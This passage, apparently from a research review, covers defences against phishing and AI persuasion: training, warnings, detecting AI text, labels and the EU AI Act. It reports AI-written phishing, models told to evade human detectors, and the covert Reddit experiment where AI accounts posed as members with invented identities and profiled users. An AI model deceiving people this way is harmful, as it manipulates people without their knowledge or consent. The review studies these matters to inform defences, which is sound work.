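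Together, the randomized trials suggest that embedded training as companies usually run it is somewhere between slightly harmful and slightly helpful. Compulsory lessons might work better, and a trial with an untrained control group could settle that. *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a 2024 follow-up by the researchers behind the first trial, found a small benefit from training, but Ho and colleagues point out that emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well. Training may therefore help mostly by reminding people that phishing exists, rather than through what the lessons teach.

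In the European trial, emails that invoked urgency or authority did no better than others, while those that asked for help or seemed to come from inside the company did slightly better. Tóth and colleagues suggest that people have become familiar with older tactics such as urgency and authority. The correlations are tiny (all below 0.1), and the trial didn't test this explanation directly.

### Warnings, fatigue and rare attacks

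Many people who fall for phishing know what it is. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) links falling for it more to a lack of attention than to a lack of knowledge. Similarly, the flattered customers in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments were too busy to think about the salesperson's motive. The phishing finding also suggests reminding people at the moment they need it, as a warning does.

In the 15-month trial, warnings worked much better than training. The company randomly assigned employees to see a short warning at the top of each fake phishing email, a detailed warning that gave reasons, or no warning. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short warning and 1,289 for the detailed one. Either warning cut clicks by about two-thirds, and giving reasons made no significant difference.

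The company put these warnings on the fake phishing emails but not on genuine emails that looked suspicious, so every warning was correct. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that some employees may have learned to treat a warning as a sure sign of phishing, or of a test. A real filter would also put warnings on many genuine emails, and the trial doesn't show how people would treat those.

It would also show the banner far more often. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. A person who sees "be careful with this email" on twenty harmless messages a day will probably stop reading it. Anthony Vance and colleagues studied habituation to security warnings in 2018, using brain imaging and a field experiment. Employees in the 15-month trial saw at most eight of its warnings, so it provides little evidence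 about habituation.

People with message fatigue still notice a message, unlike people who are habituated to it, but they are sick of it and may avoid or resist the next one. Researchers looked for fatigue in the large trials and didn't find it, although security staff often worry about it. At the hospital, employees completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones, so they were uninterested from the start rather than worn out. In the 15-month trial, employees reported suspicious emails at a steady rate, and those who were told they had been right reported more.

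Vigilance can also fail because attacks are rare. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. This low-prevalence effect is best known from tasks such as screening luggage, and Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock described it for email attacks in 2018.

Signal detection theory offers one explanation. Suppose people reject 60 of 100 phishing emails and 20 of 100 honest ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. If one message in a thousand is phishing, then out of 10,000 messages they would catch 6 phishing emails and throw away about 2,000 honest ones. That would be unworkable, so with nearly all their messages honest, they would raise their criterion, the level of suspicion they need before rejecting a message, perhaps until they lost only 1 honest message in 100. With the same d′, they would then catch just 11 of every 100 phishing emails.

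Good filters could therefore make people less watchful. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 phishing emails and causes the change just described. Without the filter, the recipient would have missed 40 of the 100. With it, only one arrives, but the recipient has an 89% chance of missing it. The filter is still clearly worth having, but it leaves people poorly prepared for the phishing emails it lets through. Tests in which half of the emails are phishing will overstate how well people would do at work.

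In a simulated attack on a hospital, Yeng (2026) found that staff who had been primed to expect an attack clicked less often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Phishing emails written by AI

People's most familiar clues to phishing are bad spelling and irrelevance to the recipient, and AI can remove both. Rozema and Davis's trial at the financial technology firm suggests how much these clues matter. They graded their emails on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Phish Scale, on which an email is harder to detect if it has fewer visible errors and fits the recipient's work better. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones, and training did not protect people. AI could therefore roughly double the number of people who click just by turning easy emails into hard ones.

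*Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a 2024 study in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside an organization were as effective as those written by communications professionals. That study used models that are now well out of date.

More recent studies have mostly asked people what they think of the emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated AI-written emails that drew on public social media data, and another rated emails labeled with the initials of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The AI-written emails scored higher for realism (4.17 against 3.77) and raised relatively little suspicion. The group that rated them knew slightly less about phishing, which may account for some of the difference.

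In the same study, the more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious people found it (a correlation of −0.49). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were only weakly personalized, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. So people seem to have learned to expect scams to be generic. That rule made sense when personalizing each message took time, but it now helps attackers who can do it quickly. Similarly, the investors in Rahman and colleagues' study noticed that the chatbot was using their personal details and trusted it no less.

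Personal details can also give an attacker away. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) notes that a message has to avoid details that would strike the recipient as wrong or unusual, and describes earlier findings on the persuasiveness of AI phishing as mixed. Its participants knew that the emails were simulations and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. People who know they are judging phishing are on their guard, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would click on a busy morning. Ratings and stated intentions can show that the old clues are disappearing, but not how many more people will be deceived.

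### How far the comparison goes

Email fraud, like AI persuasion, is cheap to send and quick to change. The record suggests that people don't become good at resisting such messages just by receiving a lot of them. They learn to spot the clues in earlier messages, and often forget to look for even those when they are busy. Most of the protection came from software that acted before they saw the message.

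Filtering software had something definite to look for in phishing emails, which have to carry a link, an attachment or a request for a password. Blacklists can also block an email by its source, without considering what it says. An argument for a policy or a product can persuade through its text alone, so it needs no link. A filter would have to judge whether the argument was misleading, and an honest argument can use the same facts and tone. People also start conversations with chatbots themselves, so a tool for blocking strangers' messages would be of little use.

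A phishing test also has a correct answer. The email either came from the bank or it didn't, and an employer can tell people within seconds that they got it wrong. Somebody who changes their mind about a tax after talking to a chatbot may never find out whether it misled them, and in some cases there is no correct answer. If immediate, accurate feedback improved employees' performance by only 1.7 points, people are unlikely to learn much faster from persuasion that gives them no feedback.

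One of the best human defenses against phishing is for employees to report suspicious emails so that their company can protect everyone else. In the 15-month trial, about 10% of the reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes of delivery. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attack reached 100 employees, one of them would very probably report it that quickly. In the trial's last five months, employees' reports led the company to 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. The company found the other emails by their similarity to the reported ones. This would be difficult if an AI wrote every message differently, and harder still if it persuaded people in private conversations.

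In other ways, persuasion is easier to live with than spam or phishing. A phisher needs only one careless click, and may have the password before the victim has second thoughts. A spammer can stay in business with one sale per 12 million messages, but an election campaign has to persuade many people and keep them persuaded until they vote. Voters therefore have time to hear the other side or forget what the chatbot said.

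## Telling AI-written text from human writing

People can no longer identify a phishing email by its spelling mistakes and generic wording, but they might still notice that a machine wrote it. Recognizing AI-written text would also help them against other covert persuasion, such as AI-written product reviews and political comments presented as human.

### Shared but mistaken clues

In experiments run before most people had used a chatbot, readers did no better than chance at telling AI-written text from human writing. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. Real users had written some, and language models of GPT-3's generation had written the rest. In the three main experiments, participants were right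 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy made no real difference (51.6%), nor did telling them after each answer whether they were right (51.2%).

Participants agreed with one another more often than chance would produce because they were using the same clues, most of which were bad. They took family stories and the word "I" as signs of a human, although both were about as common in AI text. They also took grammatical errors and long words as signs of AI, although both were more typical of the human writers.

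Participants would have distinguished AI-written text from human writing more accurately if they had relied only on nonsense and repetition. The researchers asked a separate group only whether each text was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without mentioning AI. A rule based only on this group's reports of nonsense and repetition correctly identified whether a person or AI wrote the text 58.8% of the time.

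The mistaken clues people use to spot AI writing are also easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which texts people would think a human wrote, then used it to select AI-written texts likely to pass as human. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the texts humans had written.

### Readers who write with AI

Some people have since become very good at spotting AI-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge whether nonfiction articles of up to 1,000 words were written by a person or by AI. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and AI models wrote the other half to the same headlines. Five of the freelancers often used AI for writing or editing, while the other four used it for other things or not at all.

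On the first 60 articles, the four nonfrequent users flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, a d′ of roughly 0.1. The five frequent users flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. Yet the nonfrequent users were nearly as confident, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

Nobody had trained the five readers or told them which of their answers were right. The researchers had noticed one outstanding reader in a trial and recruited four more with similar backgrounds, all of whom also did well. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for their results, but five people are too few to show how common such readers are.

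The five explained each decision. They mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of explanations, citing words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed predictable sentence patterns, a lack of surprise or humor, and quotations in which every expert talked the same way. One noticed that the models often reused the same invented names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles.

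The researchers then made the task harder. They had a model paraphrase some articles and switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that none of the readers had seen. Finally, they paid the five readers to list their clues and instructed o1-pro to avoid those clues. The table compares the readers' average individual results with their majority vote.

| AI articles written by | Caught by the average reader | Human articles the average reader wrongly flagged | Caught by majority vote |
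|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 97% |
| o1-pro, avoiding the readers' clues | 74% | 7% | 100% |

The majority vote got only one of the 300 articles wrong, but people usually judge articles alone. Nearly all of the fall in the average came from one reader, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This reader caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles, 17% of o1-pro's and none of the disguised ones. Another reader, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, did worst on Claude's articles. Clues learned from one model can therefore fail on another, especially for someone who depends on one kind of clue.

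### Practice with and without feedback

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary readers can learn to tell AI-written text from human writing. They showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same original text, one written by its author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants chose the passage they thought was human-written and rated their confidence. Half of them learned the correct answer after each decision.

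With feedback, people were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% without it. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer also rose by about 5% with each additional pair of passages. The group without feedback read just as many passages but didn't improve.

Feedback also made people's confidence match their accuracy better. Without it, they made the most errors when they were most confident, and were then right less than half the time. One reason was that participants tended to assume the easier passage to read was the human one, although they found the AI passage easier in about 70% of pairs. Those who got feedback partly unlearned this assumption.

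Two differences may explain why feedback worked here but not in Jakesch and colleagues' study. The Czech participants compared two passages side by side, which is easier than judging one alone, and GPT-4o may have a more consistent style than the earlier models. Results from paired passages probably overstate how well people detect AI text in everyday reading, where they rarely have a human version to compare.

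Participants who used AI often were no better at the Czech task than those who seldom did, which seems to contradict the results from the freelancers. How people use AI may explain the difference. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts all day knows which sentences the chatbot wrote, so the work provides labeled examples. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes pays much less attention to its prose. Someone scrolling through a mixture of human and AI comments has no labels, like the Czech participants who got no feedback. If this explanation is right, people won't become good at spotting AI text just because they see more of it.

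### Newer tests

Most recent studies still find that people struggle to tell AI-written text from human writing. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Of the 24 results for text, only two were clearly above chance. This test was somewhat strict, because Ramos based the margin of error on the number of readers, even when each reader had judged many texts. For example, two people who rated application essays were right at least 97% of the time, but their result didn't count as clearly above chance because there were only two of them.

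Expertise made a large difference in Wang, Xing and colleagues' *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025). Its 19 readers, all AI researchers or practitioners, judged text in their native languages, mostly by comparing pairs of texts, and averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. They found human writing more specific, with real names, dates and places, and more varied in length and tone. But even these experts were at chance on tweets in Arabic dialects and on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Tweets give readers little text to judge, and models imitate Wikipedia well because they were trained on so much of it.

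To recognize AI-written text, people also have to consider that it might be AI-written. In one small study that Ramos reviewed, 21 women chatted with a partner who was either a person or an AI. They identified the partner correctly 85% of the time when they knew beforehand that it might be an AI, compared with 52% when they didn't. A warning isn't always enough, though. Jakesch and colleagues' participants knew they were looking for AI-written text and still couldn't reliably identify it.

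The studies in Ramos's review came out too early to cover the strongest models of late 2026, so human readers may now do better or worse. Machines have clearly improved at detection. In early 2025, Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guidebook based on their expert readers' clues, and it caught only about 3% of the disguised articles. By November 2026, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the best commercial models matched detectors trained specifically for the job. Across 61 models, detection accuracy correlated closely with general ability (0.94). As with spam, software may eventually provide most of the protection, at least where somebody runs it.

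### The covert experiment on Reddit

In a laboratory, people know that they are looking for AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich instead tested AI-written comments on people who hadn't been told about them, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. Members post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted the comments from 34 accounts posing as ordinary members.

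*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' preliminary summary of their experiment, states that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17. Members learned of it from the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025) on April 26, about five months after it began.

That silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because members who suspected a bot may have kept it to themselves. The moderators had to explain in their announcement that discussing the fake accounts there wouldn't break one of the forum's rules. Reddit also removed 21 of the 34 accounts. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) describes the order of events as unclear, but the list the researchers gave the moderators already included removed accounts. Reddit had therefore caught some of them before the public announcement,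 though not necessarily because of how they wrote.

The comments had a style that was recognizable only when they were seen together. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an AI model to classify the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. About 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster, and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research, far more than is normal for human commenters on the forum. But the comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so hardly anyone would have seen two side by side.

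In 43% of the comments, the AI also claimed a personal identity, such as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' research had wrongly taken first-person stories, among other clues, as signs of a human writer.

The researchers measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta. For AI comments, the share was 17% when the model received only the post, and 18% when it also received a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. It was 9% for a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments, and about 3% for human comments.

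This comparison probably exaggerates the AI's advantage. The human figure includes casual replies, while the AI accounts posted the best of 16 drafts for each comment. The researchers also discarded more than half of their 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted. Still, the two better versions of the AI outperformed at least 96% of the forum's most successful debaters. The experiment can't show whether recognizing the AI would have protected anyone from being persuaded, because no comment disclosed that an AI wrote it.

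The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part and that the forum bans undisclosed AI. They also objected to the false identities and to profiling members from their posting histories. The ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. Alpert and Adams add that the researchers falsely told the models that users had given informed consent.

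The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university at first called the risks minimal, although it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members can still trust that they are talking to people. Any loss of that trust could outlast the experiment.

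### What authorship doesn't reveal

Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote a message, not whether the message is true or its sender honest. Knowing that AI wrote a message is more useful when fewer honest people use AI. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative and AI writes 90 of those. If AI also writes 90 of the 900 honest messages, half of all AI-written messages are manipulative, so spotting one is a valuable warning. If AI writes 540 of the honest messages, only one in seven AI-written messages is manipulative, not much more than the one in ten of all messages. In both cases, a reader who trusted all human writing would accept the 10 manipulative messages written by people.

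Authorship is also becoming harder to define. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, including lightly edited texts in which the model typically changed only 2% of the words. A detector using this definition would flag a person's carefully written argument even if a chatbot had only corrected the punctuation.

Detection is most useful when the sender claims to be human, as on r/ChangeMyView, because it exposes a lie. It can't help people who already know they are talking to an AI, such as the investors in Rahman and colleagues' study.

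## What labels and warnings do

Websites and governments can label AI content or warn people about persuasion, instead of leaving them to detect AI themselves. An AI label is a notice that AI wrote some content. Forewarning means telling people, before a message arrives, that someone will try to persuade them. For example, a customer who hears that an adviser earns a commission knows to be careful, whether the adviser is a person or a chatbot.

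The Persuasion Knowledge Model gives a reason to expect a warning to do more than a label. People have to think of a motive for a remark before they see it as a tactic, and a label doesn't supply one. In Campbell and Kirmani's research, busy customers grew more suspicious of a flattering salesperson when something brought ulterior motives to mind.

### Forewarning before chatbots

The usual explanation for why forewarning works is that people start arguing against the message before they hear it. A student who learns that a speaker will call for higher bus fares has a few minutes to think of objections. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo studied this in *Forewarning, cognitive responding, and resistance to persuasion* (1977) by having people list their thoughts between the warning and the message. Warned people listed objections to the message and support for their own views. After hearing the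 message, they disagreed with its position more than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled the experiments on forewarning. In 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, warned people moved 0.38 standard deviations less than people who got the same message without a warning. The difference was in that direction in all but one study. But the message still had some effect on warned people. In the seven studies that also had a group with no message, warned people ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the persuader's position than that group.

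The effect of a warning depended on whether people cared about the topic. In several experiments, researchers told college students about a new university policy, such as a compulsory final exam, that would start either right away or years later. Across six experiments that varied the stakes in ways like this, a warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered to people and by 0.01 when it didn't. In three studies where people did an unrelated, distracting task between the warning and the message, the warning made no significant difference. Both results fit the idea that people resist by thinking up counterarguments, which takes motivation and attention.

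Warnings often made people more favorable to a message before they heard it. In 20 studies that measured attitudes at that point, warned people had shifted 0.37 standard deviations toward the position they were about to hear. The shift was largest when they expected an expert, and it disappeared when researchers told them the message was canceled. Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to lose an argument agree early to avoid feeling gullible later. The attitudes people report just after a warning may therefore reflect their self-image as much as their views on the topic.

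This evidence doesn't show that forewarning improves discernment. Wood and Quinn describe warned people's thinking as biased. They also found no sign that the strength of the persuader's arguments changed how much a warning helped, but 17 studies averaging about 95 people each could easily have missed a difference.

### Labels that name AI as the author

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes or importing prescription drugs. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model trained in US policy had generated the message, others that a policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about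 the author.

Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from -1.73 to 1.96. So if the label did weaken the messages, it probably reduced their effect by less than two points. The label didn't detectably change how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

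Disbelief in the labels can't explain this, because 92.0% of the people who saw either label believed it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded the rest, the difference between the AI label and no label was still close to zero (0.09 points). The difference between the AI label and the human label grew from 1.0 to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance, so a named human expert may be slightly more persuasive. The comparison with no label matters more for judging a labeling law, since human writing would presumably carry no label.

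Some features of the study may have made labels look weaker than they are. The AI label called the model an "expert", which could have offset any distrust of AI. Of the people who saw no label, 31% already believed that AI had written the message. The researchers also chose little-discussed policies so that the messages could change people's minds, but warnings in older studies had no effect on topics people didn't care about. Gallegos and colleagues recruited the participants in July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since then.

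Other research on text also mostly finds that the source matters little. Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, summarized in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behavior. AI was somewhat worse at changing people's stated intentions. An exception is research by Ji and Zhang, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it.

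Labels on pictures do seem to work. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated images lowered people's belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This may be because a picture of a flooded town is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph. The quality of an argument about drug prices doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a reader who ignores its label isn't necessarily being careless.

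### A warning about motives

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning about motives in September 2026, in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot about politics, some participants read a short paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. According to the paragraph, the models make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". Participants also read that someone can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue.

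In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as gun background checks or the death penalty. The chatbot argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale.

Without the warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points toward the chatbot's side. The warning reduced this movement by an estimated 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%) in one calculation and by 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4), a quarter of 8.4, in another. The estimates differ apparently because the movement varied a lot from topic to topic and each calculation weights the topics differently. The estimate in points is a better guide to how much the warning reduced opinion change.

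Some of the change in people's answers may not have been persuasion. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and here a milder answer usually counted as moving toward the chatbot's position. A warning wouldn't prevent that drift, so it may have blocked more than half of the real persuasion.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot had instructions to argue for. The added detail made no detectable difference, even though it told them what to argue against. The general warning reduced movement by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. Wood and Quinn report similar resistance in older research whether a warning gave only the intent to persuade, only the topic and position, or all of these. So a company that wants to warn its users doesn't need to know what instructions a particular chatbot has received.

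The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in generative AI (a fall of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the protection was fairly specific. The experiments didn't test discernment, though, because every chatbot in them was trying to persuade. A chatbot giving balanced advice might have lost half its influence too. The researchers say future work should look at persuasion that benefits people.

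### Warnings that made little difference

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discrediting AI in advance protects people from being persuaded by it, in two experiments with a total of 1,223 participants. In the first, Americans read a one-sided article that ChatGPT had written in favor of trickle-down economics. Some first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI reflects human biases, sometimes makes absurd claims and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but they agreed with the article's reasoning about as much as people who hadn't read the passage. The second experiment gave the same result.

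The article was also about as influential with a human byline as with ChatGPT's. Adding ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", didn't reduce its influence either. In the second experiment, correcting the article's claims afterwards did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the passage about AI eliminated it.

Trust in AI seems to make only a modest difference to how persuasive it is, which may explain why people can lose trust in a source and still follow it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) pooled three experiments in which a chatbot argued people out of conspiracy theories. Each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, went with about 2.1 more points of belief change on a 100-point scale. Even people with fairly low trust changed their beliefs by about 10.7 points. If trust matters this little, a warning that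 lowers it slightly is unlikely to make AI much less persuasive.

The same researchers forewarned 132 people that the chatbot would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points for people who weren't warned. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. Costello and colleagues calculated a probability of at least 97% that the chatbot had at least half of its usual effect on forewarned people. A reduction as large as the one Orchinik and Rand found is therefore unlikely here, but a reduction of a quarter or a third is quite possible.

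Warnings also failed to eliminate the persuasive advantage of microtargeting, which means sending people messages chosen to suit their personal characteristics. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which 1,767 people rated real political ads from Facebook. Each person saw five ads that didn't suit their personality and ten that did. Five of those ten came with a pop-up. In the later studies, people read in the pop-up that the ad's style seemed tailored to appeal to them and that microtargeting was the likely reason.

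On a five-point scale, people rated ads that suited them 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than other ads. The pop-up warning lowered those ratings by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points in the three studies. Carrella and colleagues conclude that these effects are practically zero, but they counted anything below 0.126 points as negligible, and the whole advantage of targeting wasn't much larger than that. In the third study, the only one where the pop-up had a statistically significant effect, it removed about a third of the advantage. In the other two, it removed about an eighth and a fifth. The paper's title is accurate, since the warning didn't eliminate the advantage, but the warning may have reduced it.

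The ratings are also an indirect measure, and researchers disagree about how well they track real changes of mind. Carrella and colleagues do cite a study in which anti-vaping ads that people rated as more persuasive left them less open to vaping much later. A notice that an ad suits your personality also isn't obviously negative, and the researchers point out that some participants may have taken the pop-up as a recommendation.

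### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why only one of the notices clearly worked.

| Study | What the notice told people | Format | Topic | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI model wrote this | Text | Little-discussed policies | None detected |
| Spearing and colleagues | AI is biased and makes things up | Text | Trickle-down economics | None detected |
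| Carrella and colleagues | This ad seems tailored to you | Text | Political ads | Very small, in people's own ratings |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to change your mind | Conversation | Conspiracy theories people believed | None detected, but a moderate cut is possible |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives and may be selective | Conversation | Contested political issues | Cut by 48% |

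**Motive or source.** The notices about authorship and reliability failed, and the clearest success came from one that mentioned motives. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, even people who got no warning knew they were talking to an AI, and they still moved 8.4 points, so knowing the source evidently wasn't enough to prevent persuasion. Research on human sources points the same way. Spearing and colleagues report that in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), people relied less on misinformation when they learned of the source's conflict of interest. But learning of a source's poor track record, which isn't a motive, also worked in that research. And Spearing and colleagues cite a study in which it made no difference whether a correction blamed the misinformation on deliberate deception or an honest mistake.

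Only one experiment varied motive and source separately, and it didn't measure persuasion. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to judge a description of a political campaign contacting someone. The contact came from either a person or a chatbot, and its purpose was either to inform or to persuade. People found the contact less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it was meant to persuade, and also when it came from a chatbot. Both the persuasive purpose and the chatbot also lowered their trust in the organization responsible. So people object to AI as a messenger, but Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest they can still accept its message.

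The clear success among labels and warnings was in conversation, and most of the failures were with text. In a conversation, a warned person can act on the warning, for example by asking for the other side. There is also more persuasion for a warning to reduce, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. But format can't be the whole explanation, because warnings also worked in the older forewarning research, which used speeches and written messages. Labels also seem to do little in conversation. Gallegos and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were about as persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human, although a study of 554 people described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* found a larger effect when people believed their partner was human.

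Whether to build denser housing depends partly on what people value, and each side has decent arguments, so someone who learns that the chatbot may be giving only one side has good reason to be cautious. A popular conspiracy theory is usually false, and evidence against it still counts even if the chatbot is trying to persuade. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, so most of the usual effect came from the evidence. If warnings weaken one-sided arguments but not solid evidence, they improve people's discernment. However, the two notices also differed in wording. Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, but not that it might be selective with the facts. An experiment could settle this by giving the same warning before both honest and misleading conversations.

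How much participants cared about the topic may also matter. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies few people had firm views on, and Spearing and colleagues chose trickle-down economics for much the same reason. Judging by older research, even a good warning might have failed on such topics. A lack of firm views can't explain the conspiracy result, because those participants believed their theories strongly.

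People who have just read that AI may manipulate them can guess what the researchers hope to see. They might report little change to be helpful, or to avoid looking gullible, even if the chatbot had moved them. Two of Orchinik and Rand's results count against this. Telling people exactly what the chatbot was doing made the researchers' hopes more obvious but didn't increase the warning's effect. People who wanted to please the researchers would probably also have reported less trust in AI, but participants didn't. The first experiment also had participants choose which of two housing charities should get $100. Because this choice had real consequences, it could have been a good check, but the main result averages it with four attitude questions. In Spearing and colleagues' study, by contrast, people reported less trust after reading a passage that urged them to trust less, and nothing else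 changed, so their answers about trust may partly reflect politeness.

Motive is the best explanation of the pattern, but the evidence for it comes largely from one pair of experiments by one team. The warning's wording may have mattered as much as the motive. The successful warning gave people a reason to be suspicious and also something specific to look for, an argument that leaves out the other side.

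### Repeated warnings

Orchinik and Rand's participants saw one warning, had one conversation and answered the questions immediately afterwards. Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the message followed within 15 minutes of the warning. These experiments therefore don't show whether a warning still helps days later or after people have seen it many times. If a chatbot company showed the warning before every conversation, most of the people seeing it would want something like a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. They might well become habituated to it, as employees may to a warning banner on harmless emails. The closest evidence comes from ChatGPT's permanent notice about mistakes, which did not help readers in Spearing and colleagues' study. But that notice is much vaguer than the warning that worked, so habituation may not be the reason it failed.

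Persuaders could adapt too. If users have all read that AI emphasizes one side, persuaders might have the chatbot open by conceding a few points to the other. Distraction is a simpler problem. A few minutes on an unrelated task cancelled the effect of the older warnings, and people usually come to a chatbot with a task in mind. Repeating the warning when the chatbot starts to argue for something might help, but only if someone can tell when that is. The effects of longer training might outlast those of a one-paragraph warning, but the training would take more of people's time.

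### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is mainly about disclosing when a message comes from AI. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This second duty has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign that checks its AI-written leaflets and publishes them under its own name may therefore not need a label. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set both duties to start on August 2, 2026.

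These duties can expose accounts like the fake members of r/ChangeMyView. They also let people who dislike AI-written content avoid it, which is reason enough for a label even if it changes nobody's mind. But Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to disclose that its operator has told it to argue for one side. A company can follow the law by telling users they are talking to an AI and still leave them as open to persuasion as the unwarned group in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

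## Training people to resist

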